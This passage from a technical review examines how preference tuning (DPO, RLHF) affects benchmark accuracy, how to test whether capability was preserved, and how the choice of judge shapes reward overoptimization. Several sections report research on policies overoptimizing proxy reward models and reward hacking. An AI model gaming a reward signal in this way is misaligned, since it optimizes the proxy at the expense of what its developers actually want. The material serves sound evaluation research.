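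There is too little evidence to conclude that the policy's legal reasoning survived. Only about 35 responses contained an answer, and the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, the policy answered five and got one right. The original model was also barely better than chance, so it had little measurable ability to lose.

Sahoo and Shenk note that they stopped every response at 256 tokens, and that the average response in the second half of training had 250. The policy may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or the limit may have cut off the final line. They propose testing the same policy with a higher limit. One could also append "Answer:" to each unfinished response and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which would recover an answer to every question.

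A developer should therefore run both kinds of test. If option-scored accuracy holds steady and written accuracy falls, the developer should first check the responses, the extraction rule and the length limit. If both fall well below their starting values, lost ability becomes more likely. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives another reason to include written answers. It shows that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question, by using clues in the options. It proposes hiding the options, letting the model write freely, and having a second language model compare the response with a reference answer. This method agreed with human grading better than multiple choice did and tolerates differences in wording, but it again relies on an automatic judge.

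### A false collapse and a real one

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, separated format from ability in a preference-optimization run. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, was first fine-tuned on questions about company filings and then trained on 549 fixed preference pairs. In 378 pairs, the chosen response was a detailed analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, the two responses called different software tools and only one was correct.

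The training loss was length-normalized DPO plus a supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{g(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{g(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \lambda\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}, \qquad \beta = \lambda = 0.5$$

Here $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $g(y)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss. Dividing by length stops the policy from fitting the style pairs through length alone. The second term keeps the probability of the chosen responses high, and developers also use it to counter capability loss.

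Yuan trained eight seeds for 180 steps each and tested them on three tasks with 160 questions per task. In extraction, the policy had to copy a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date from a passage. In the JSON task, it had to write a correctly formatted tool call. In routing, it had to reply with one of five category labels. The policy wrote every answer itself, always choosing the most probable next token.

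| Task | Accuracy before | Mean accuracy after | Change (points) | Range over seeds after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | 93.75–100% |
| JSON calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | 92.50–96.88% |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | 48.75–76.88% |

The average of the three changes is −11.4 points, which describes none of the tasks.

Partway through training, extraction also appeared to have collapsed, with a mean accuracy of 0.616 over the eight seeds under strict string matching. The policy had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and strict matching counted every such answer as wrong. After Yuan normalized the section numbers, accuracy at the same checkpoint was 0.988. In the first seed, this formatting difference accounted for 69 of the 72 apparent errors. Yuan discovered the problem in a pilot and chose the normalization rule before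 running the main experiment, so the rule could not have been chosen to improve that experiment's results.

Whether "1" is acceptable depends on the use. A person would understand it, but a program that searches for "Item 1" would fail. This formatting fault is easy to fix, whereas a policy that extracts the wrong section needs retraining.

Routing failed in both ways. Yuan counted a response as a format failure if it did not begin with one of the five labels, for example when the policy invented the label "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Their rate was near zero early on, reached 19.6% in the middle of training and ended at 10.6%. The share of valid but wrong labels rose throughout, from 14.8% after 20 steps to 25.8% at the end. Routing accuracy recovered slightly in the second half, from 58.7% to 63.6%, but only because the policy invented fewer labels, while its choices among the real ones kept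 getting worse.

In the JSON task, 35 of the 45 errors that training introduced across the eight seeds were wrong stock symbols inside otherwise valid calls. Only three were format failures, so checking that the output was valid JSON would have missed nearly all of them.

The routing answers looked least like the long analyses that the training pairs favored, and Yuan suggests that this mismatch explains the pattern. Three tasks are too few to establish that, particularly since extraction also had no training pairs of its own and was almost unaffected. Yuan also tested only one 4-billion-parameter model, updated 0.034% of its parameters, and used artificial pairs that were easy to tell apart. The study shows that a single training run can leave performance on one task nearly unchanged while making it much worse on another, but not how often this happens in larger models or with human preferences.

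### Testing whether capability was preserved

Researchers often claim that capability was preserved because the change was not statistically significant. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes this as a common error. A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption of no change, and a small or noisy experiment may not provide enough evidence to reject that assumption even when the change is large.

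In Oh and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, the Beaver-7B judge and random pair selection, the mean capability change over three seeds was −9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. This change is not significantly different from zero in a standard t-test, but the 90% interval runs from about −36 to +17 points, so the data are also compatible with total collapse.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof: it assumes that an important change has occurred and looks for evidence against that. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST:

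1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin $m$, the largest change that would not matter in practice.
2. Calculate the mean change $\bar\Delta$ and its standard error.
3. Test whether the data rule out a fall of $m$ points or more.
4. Test whether they rule out a rise of $m$ points or more.
5. Conclude that the two models are equivalent within $\pm m$ only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

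This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. A developer who would welcome an increase needs only the test in step 3.

Yuan set the margin at five points. For extraction, the eight seeds had a mean change of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 2.28. With eight seeds the 90% interval extends 1.895 standard errors on each side:

$$-0.55 \pm 1.895 \times \frac{2.28}{\sqrt{8}} \;\approx\; -0.55 \pm 1.53$$

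The interval, from about −2.1 to +1.0, lies well inside ±5. Yuan also calculated an interval by resampling the 160 questions. It ran from −1.8 to +0.9, so extraction passed using either interval.

The JSON result shows why both intervals are useful. The interval over seeds, −4.56 to −2.47, would pass the equivalence test, but the interval over questions, −5.31 to −1.95, does not, so Yuan could not claim equivalence. Five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 errors, so a different sample of questions could have shown a larger loss. Both intervals exclude zero, which is good evidence of a small loss. For routing, both intervals lay entirely below −24 points.

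Nearly identical p-values can come with very different evidence that two methods perform equally well. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared a more efficient way of fine-tuning a model with the usual one over eight seeds. The difference was −0.08 points on GSM8K (p = 0.753 in an ordinary t-test) and +0.30 points on Spider, a database-query test (p = 0.771). Neither difference is significant, but the GSM8K results established equivalence within one point, while the Spider results varied too much to establish it even within two.

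A difference can also be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports a significant difference between the two languages for four of its models, yet every model passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin. If the same margin were used to test preference tuning, a model could pass despite any loss short of what this report defines as capability collapse, so passing would be weak evidence that the tuning had done no harm.

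Readers may disagree with a developer's margin, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that the data support. For Yuan's extraction results, that margin would be about ±2.1 points, and readers could decide whether that is close enough.

The width of the interval depends on how the developer compares the answers. Both models answer the same questions, so the useful information is in the questions on which they differ. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that treating the two accuracies as independent exaggerates the uncertainty, by a factor of about 2.2 when accuracy is near 50% and one answer in ten changes between right and wrong. If $b$ questions go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, out of $N$, then

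$$\hat\Delta = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{b+c}{N} - \hat\Delta^2\right)}$$

Suppose that after preference optimization, a policy misses 60 of 1,000 benchmark questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answers 40 it used to miss. Its accuracy has fallen by two points, with a standard error of one point and a 90% interval from −3.6 to −0.4. The interval is entirely below zero, which is evidence of a real fall. It is also entirely above −5, so the policy passes a margin of five points, but it extends below −2, so the policy fails a margin of two. If the starting accuracy was 65%, treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of more than two points, and the fall would look like noise.

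Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed, but its constant is too small. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within $m$ when there is truly no difference, the formula should be

$$N = \left(\frac{2.93}{m}\right)^2 \times \frac{b+c}{N_0}$$

where $m$ is a proportion and $(b+c)/N_0$ is the share of answers that changed in a trial set of $N_0$ questions. Singh uses 2.49 instead of 2.93, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but both tests then succeed together only about 60% of the time. If 10% of answers change, a margin of five points needs about 340 questions, two points about 2,150, and one point about 8,600. Singh's own tables are therefore too low, and they use change rates from compressed models. Preference tuning may alter more answers, so a developer should measure the rate on the actual policy.

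A model's score can also stay the same when many of its answers change. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two accuracies were equal, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. It therefore helps to report $b$ and $c$ as well as their difference.

### A minimum protocol

Six pieces of information are enough for another person to judge a reported capability change.

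1. **Starting checkpoint.** Score the exact model from which preference training began, with the same software, prompts and numerical precision as the policy. A published score for the base model is no substitute. Kübler and colleagues note that one model can produce different text on different hardware even at temperature zero, so it is worth scoring the starting checkpoint twice to see how much it varies.

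2. **Suite.** Name each test, its number of questions, its layout and its chance floor, and give the results test by test as well as the mean. Include option-scored and written tests, with at least one whose answers look unlike the preference data. Routing played that part in Yuan's study, and without it the loss would have looked minor.

3. **Decoding.** State the temperature, the prompt template, the length limit and the rule for extracting answers. Settle that rule before the final run. Count the responses that reach the limit, since a policy that has learned to write more will reach it more often.

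4. **Format-failure rate.** For both models, report the share of responses with no readable answer. Then give accuracy over all questions and accuracy among readable answers, with the number of answers behind the second figure.

5. **Per-seed results.** List every seed. If one training run in five collapses, three seeds will all miss it about half the time and eight seeds about 17% of the time. Three good runs are therefore poor evidence that a recipe is safe, while one collapsed run is enough to show that it isn't.

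6. **Intervals.** Choose the margin in advance and report 90% intervals over seeds and over questions. Save each model's answer to every question so that others can repeat the calculation. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had set a numerical margin beforehand or released the answers needed to check it.

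## How much accuracy ordinary preference tuning costs

Published runs with ordinary data and settings give developers a rough baseline for judging whether a three-point loss in accuracy is unusual. In the DPO runs compared below, mean accuracy changed by between about −5 and +4 points, and scores on individual tests changed much more.

### Early results from RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its tuned versions on public language tests. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

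| Test | Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| QuAC, questions in a conversation | F1 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage | F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| French to English translation | BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |
| HellaSwag | Accuracy | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another | Accuracy | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 |

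F1 and BLEU measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference. The largest losses were on tests with written answers. Accuracy on RTE rose by 13 points, but that test has only 277 questions.

Most of the fall in DROP accuracy happened during supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the final policy with GPT-3 would overstate the loss from RLHF. The middle column only approximates RLHF's starting point, because RLHF began from a separate fine-tuned checkpoint that was trained for fewer passes over the demonstrations and also on some pretraining text.

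Answer format may explain part of the loss. The evaluation cut each response at the first line break, and F1 penalizes extra words, so a policy that answered in full sentences would lose points even when it was right. Worked examples in the prompt should have made the expected format clear, but the SQuADv2 score still fell from 65.9 after supervised fine-tuning to 52.0 after RLHF. With pretraining text mixed into the RLHF updates, the score was 69.9.

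Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the effect on accuracy depended on model size. They trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and compared them with the untuned versions on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models lost accuracy, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same when it did. Models already trained on code showed the same pattern on HumanEval, a programming test, even though the preference data contained very little code.

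Capability loss can grow with model size. In the InstructGPT results, the SQuADv2 score fell between GPT-3 and the RLHF policy by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. QuAC, DROP and translation scores also fell most in the largest model.

The two studies mostly used different tests, but their results differ even on HellaSwag, where the 175-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points and Anthropic's larger models gained. Several other differences could contribute. Bai and colleagues listed the answer options in the prompt, which they note tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Their preference data came mainly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it resembled the larger policies' output. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the largest.

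### The same pairs with two starting models

A more recent experiment shows how much the starting model matters. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, applied DPO to two instruction-tuned models using HH-RLHF, the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. These are the results of training on all 43,835 helpfulness pairs:

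| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84.9 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 80.6 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 66.5 | 62.8 | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| MMLU, knowledge of many subjects | 68.8 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 83.6 | 81.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| **Mean** | **76.9** | **71.5** | **81.5** | **79.2** |

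Llama lost 5.4 points on average and Qwen lost 2.3. Training on the harmlessness pairs instead cost them 5.4 and 1.5 points.

Some of these changes are more reliable than others. Llama answered about 114 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly, far more than chance differences between questions would explain. On HumanEval, it solved only six fewer of the 164 problems. Qwen's losses also depended on the training data. With helpfulness pairs, its GSM8K score held steady but its HumanEval score fell by 4.9 points. With harmlessness pairs, its GSM8K score fell by 3.3 points and its HumanEval score did not change. The paper's tables give one score per run and no spread over seeds, so such differences between single tests may not recur.

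Kim and colleagues trained fairly hard, making three passes over the data and updating every weight with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Training on a random 5% of the helpfulness pairs lowered Llama's accuracy by only 2.1 points.

The experiment measured alignment by ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, which rose from 61.6% to 65.4% for Llama on helpfulness. It therefore does not show how much the training improved win-rate.

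### A stable mean with a large loss in mathematics

The paper that introduced the SimPO method, *SimPO* (2024), reports both win-rates and benchmark scores. It compares nine preference-optimization methods on four starting models. Two of these are base models after supervised fine-tuning, and two are publicly released instruction-tuned models. The DPO results are below, with length-controlled win-rates against a version of GPT-4:

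| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 win-rate | GSM8K | MMLU change | TruthfulQA change | Mean change, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 8.4 → 15.1 | 28.1 → 21.8 | −1.6 | +12.7 | +1.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 26.8 | 40.5 → 40.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 6.2 → 18.2 | 46.3 → 38.7 | −0.6 | +8.2 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 → 40.3 | 68.7 → 49.8 | −0.2 | +7.4 | −1.0 |

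Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 18.9 points on GSM8K, but its mean score fell by only one point because several other scores rose. A one-point drop in the mean is well short of capability collapse, but the GSM8K drop would be a serious loss for anyone who wanted the model to do arithmetic. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained almost ten points of win-rate with no measurable loss of accuracy, so a higher win-rate does not always come with a loss in mathematics.

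Some of the TruthfulQA gains may come from training on the test's own questions. The base models were trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and Kim and Lee found 747 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions word for word in their copy of it. The SimPO experiments may have used a version with the same overlap. Without TruthfulQA, DPO's mean changes become −0.4, +0.6, −0.2 and −2.7 points, in the order of the table.

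Results for the other methods suggest a trade-off between win-rate and mathematical accuracy, at least for the Llama models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the methods that gained most on AlpacaEval 2 also tended to lose most on GSM8K, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across the nine methods. The four methods whose loss includes a supervised term lost only 1.3 to 4.1 points in mathematics, but their win-rates rose by at most 5.3 points, compared with 14.3 for DPO. The correlation is 0.75 for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, 0.47 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.25 for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B. ORPO, one of the four, scored 14 points higher on GSM8K than the fine-tuned Mistral-7B and also had a higher win-rate.

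The paper suggests several possible causes for the drop in mathematics accuracy, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and testing. It also notes that changing one token can make a mathematical answer wrong, so DPO may learn little from two nearly identical solutions. Relabelling the Llama-3-8B-Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model reduced DPO's drop in GSM8K accuracy from 18.9 to 14.2 points, so weak labels can explain only part of the drop. The benchmark results do not separate wrong answers from answers in an unexpected format, so the template mismatch remains a possible cause.

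### Runs in which accuracy rose

Preference tuning can also improve benchmark scores substantially. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) evaluated Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, before and after DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data. To build that dataset, its developers had GPT-4o score many strong models' responses to about 271,000 prompts.

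After DPO, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 84.2% on GSM8K, from 31.2% to 42.6% on the harder mathematics test MATH, and from 71.3% to 80.4% on IFEval. MMLU rose by 3.7 points and HumanEval fell by 1.5. The reported average of all eleven scores rose by 5.8 points. Without AlpacaEval 2, which a judge scores, the average rose by 4.3 points.

The gains did not require a strong model to write the responses. Geng and colleagues replaced every chosen response with one from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected response with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and Tülu improved by the same 4.3 points on the ten tests. They argue that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, by contrast, improved Tülu only when a stronger model had written them.

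Training on better responses can even do harm. Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu on chosen responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. Tülu's average score fell below its starting value in both cases. DPO had lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, and the researchers suggest that it was teaching Tülu to avoid responses better than its own.

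A similar recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 73.5% to 83.1% with the preference data made for it, and to 80.6% with pairs from the two small Qwen models.

Kim and Lee also report gains, but their evidence is weaker. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, and GSM8K accuracy rose in all four, by 2.6 to 17.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 58.4% to 75.7%, but the same model scored 84.1% before any preference tuning in tests by Kim, Lian and colleagues. Kim and Lee's starting score was probably low because of answer format, so the gain may not reflect better mathematics. Their other academic test, GPQA, consists of difficult science questions with four options. All four models started near the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

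### What distinguishes the losses from the gains

GSM8K appears in all of the DPO studies, so it offers the easiest comparison:

| Study | Starting model | Preference pairs | Amount of training | GSM8K change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimPO* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own responses, ranked by a small reward model | 1 pass | −18.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HH-RLHF helpfulness, human labels | 43,835 pairs, 3 passes | −8.6 |
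| *SimPO* | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | UltraFeedback | 1 pass | −7.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HH-RLHF helpfulness, human labels | 43,835 pairs, 3 passes | −0.2 |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own responses over those of a 3B model | 50,000 pairs | +0.5 |
| Kim and Lee | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 21,828 pairs, 4 passes, small added weights only | +3.9 |
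| Geng and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Tülu 3 data | About 271,000 prompts | +8.2 |

Score changes vary most consistently with task type. MMLU stayed within four points of its starting value in every DPO run with a reported score, while mathematics and instruction-following scores rose or fell by much more. A policy has more chances to make a mistake in a multi-step solution than in a choice among four options. The evaluation is also more likely to score a correct multi-step solution as wrong, so the larger swings do not necessarily mean larger changes in ability.

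ARC-Challenge accuracy fell by at most 3.8 points in the HH-RLHF runs, and ARC accuracy rose by 1.8 to 4.3 points after DPO in the SimPO experiments. Compared with these changes, the five-point loss that Oh and colleagues measured for Qwen3-1.7B on seven multiple-choice tests is large. However, Qwen3-1.7B is much smaller than the models in those experiments and may have been easier to damage.

**The starting model** matters, since Llama and Qwen lost different amounts of accuracy when trained on the same preference pairs with the same settings. A model fresh from supervised fine-tuning may also have more to gain, which would fit the Tülu and OLMo results. But the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in the SimPO experiments was at the same stage and lost 7.7 points on GSM8K, so starting from that stage does not by itself prevent a loss.

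The effects of the data and the amount of training are hard to separate. The closest comparison is between two training runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with similar numbers of pairs. The model lost 8.6 points on GSM8K and 9.9 on IFEval with HH-RLHF, but gained 0.5 and 1.8 when Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller Llama model. Weak responses alone are not enough to explain the difference. The HH-RLHF responses came from 2022 models and are probably worse than Llama's own, but pairs of weak responses slightly improved the same model in another of Geng and colleagues' experiments.

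A control experiment suggests that the training settings affected how much accuracy was lost. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels and taught Llama to prefer the smaller model's responses, its average fell by only 0.7 points. If reversed preferences did so little damage, the updates were probably small, and training on HH-RLHF with the same settings might also have reduced accuracy less. Alternatively, the two Llama models' responses may have been so similar that it made little difference which set was preferred. Training one model on both datasets with the same learning rate and number of steps would distinguish these explanations.

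The learning rate cannot fully explain the losses either. The SimPO experiments made one pass over the data and searched learning rates of at most 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate in the HH-RLHF runs, yet they produced the largest loss in the table. In those experiments, the SimPO method lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.9 and 5.2 points on the Mistral models, at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, and by 14.8 and 18.0 points on the Llama models, at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The larger losses on the Llama models could come from either the higher learning rates or the model family.

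For a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, a mean loss of one or two points is within the ordinary range, and a loss of five is at its edge. A fall of more than four points on MMLU would be unusual and worth investigating even if the mean looked normal. GSM8K needs a separate check in every run because ordinary settings have produced both large gains and large losses on it.

### Models above 8 billion parameters

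These ranges may not apply to larger models. All of the DPO scores above come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models appear only in the two studies from 2022, which used older models and RLHF instead of DPO, and which disagree about the effect of size.

Larger models are usually trained with different settings. *Tulu 3* (2024) applied DPO to models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a lower learning rate and a larger batch size for the larger model, following common practice in supervised fine-tuning. If the larger model loses less accuracy under such a recipe, the gentler updates may be responsible rather than its size. Testing the effect of size would require training each model at several learning rates and comparing them at equal gains in win-rate, since a model that has changed little will usually have lost little accuracy.

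## Choosing the judge: which proxies lead to collapse

Developers usually have several judges to choose from, but few of the runs compared so far varied the judge alone. The runs also differed in starting model, data and settings. Experiments with reward models suggest that a weaker judge does more damage to preference quality. The evidence on benchmark accuracy comes mainly from Oh and colleagues, who found that a weaker judge did more damage on one kind of data but not on another.

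### How overoptimization depends on the proxy

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy by two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the user receives the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but it does change the distribution of text that users see.

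Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors erode that improvement. Each method has its own values. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

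| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which the gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence at that peak. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times its own peak's distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The proxy score can keep rising throughout.

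The best-of-n peak depends heavily on $\beta$. In a hypothetical case with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4. The divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 148 samples per prompt. A better proxy with half the $\beta$ moves the peak to a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples, so in practice nobody would overoptimize that proxy by sampling. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$.

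Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times brought none.

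Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. This is weak evidence about much larger policies because only two sizes were tested.

Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of data more precisely, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold gain rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. $\sqrt{\log M}$ is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. The linear relationship still fitted well when random noise changed a third of the labels. These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether a policy in training follows the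 same curve.

These curves show gold reward, which stands for human preference, rather than benchmark accuracy. InstructGPT showed that people can prefer a policy that has become worse at reading comprehension, so a developer cannot infer when capability begins to fall from the divergence at which gold reward peaks. The proxies in each study were also trained on labels from one gold model and differed mainly in size and amount of data. Ready-made judges also differ in the purpose they were built for, so one judge can be "weaker" than another in several ways.

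### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, most of which require the judge to pick the one correct response out of four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the strong open judge in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, averages 78.4 on it. Its scores range from 50.0 for checking precise instructions to 94.0 for safety and 96.4 for spotting off-topic answers. Random choice would score 25 on each of those three parts.

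A reward model's average score is a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. Malik and colleagues found that policy quality can fall significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different base models, so the top-scoring reward model may be the wrong choice for a given policy.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured each policy's gain with a separate gold reward model. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

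Their theory offers a reason. Reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of responses that are already fairly likely and that score above the policy's average. The cost of a judge's error therefore depends on where it occurs:

- If the judge overrates a bad response but still scores it below the policy's average, the policy will usually not learn it.
- If the policy almost never writes the response, the error has little effect at first.
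- If the judge underrates a mediocre response, the error can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling there.
- If the judge overrates a bad response that the policy often writes, training can make that response dominant.

Ordinary accuracy counts all four errors equally. Shang and colleagues built a version that ignores some of the harmless errors. It usually predicted the policy's gain better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, so they explain the pattern but don't provide a reliable way to score judges.

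Accuracy also depends on whose responses the judge reads. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying how many of the training pairs came from that policy. These are three of them:

| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
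|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A public benchmark resembles the last column and would favor the model in the bottom row, which was the least accurate of the five on the text it had to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

Their main result concerns reward variance, which measures how far apart a judge's scores are for responses the policy is likely to write. If the scores are nearly equal, reinforcement learning receives almost no signal, even if the judge ranks the responses perfectly. Variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass over the data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. One judge in the comparison was perfectly accurate but had deliberately been given low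 variance, which helps explain the negative correlation.

Score variance should matter much less in online DPO. The DPO loss uses only the judge's choice between two responses, so shrinking every gap between scores would leave every label unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example of such a harmless error, which is adding a constant to every score without changing any ranking. The judge's accuracy in ranking pairs of responses from the current policy is a more relevant measure for online DPO.

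Which judge looks better can also depend on when the developer stops training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares 4-billion-parameter language models that judge in writing, with and without special training for the task. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy trained by the specially trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which chess uses for head-to-head results. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained by the ordinary judge. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy trained by the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout. A developer who ran only the first comparison and stopped at step 460 would have wrongly concluded that the ordinary judge can produce the better policy.

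### An experiment that varied the judge

Oh and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs for each of three settings: harmlessness and helpfulness from HH-RLHF, and general instruction following from UltraFeedback. They first gave each model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then ran online DPO for 625 steps with batches of 64. For online DPO they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

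The small policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B, and some runs also used Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers chose DeBERTa as a deliberately weak judge, Beaver-7B as a safety judge and Skywork as a strong reward model. They also prompted three sizes of GPT-5, using minimal reasoning, to compare responses.

The table gives the results for randomly selected pairs. Each cell holds the win-rate and then the capability change in points, as means and standard deviations over three seeds. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

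| Judge | Policy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.737 ± 0.387; −11.54 ± 16.03 | 0.961 ± 0.013; +2.24 ± 0.88 | 0.807 ± 0.020; +1.11 ± 0.57 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.979 ± 0.013; −5.33 ± 1.50 | 0.890 ± 0.002; +0.80 ± 0.23 | 0.743 ± 0.045; +0.85 ± 0.51 |
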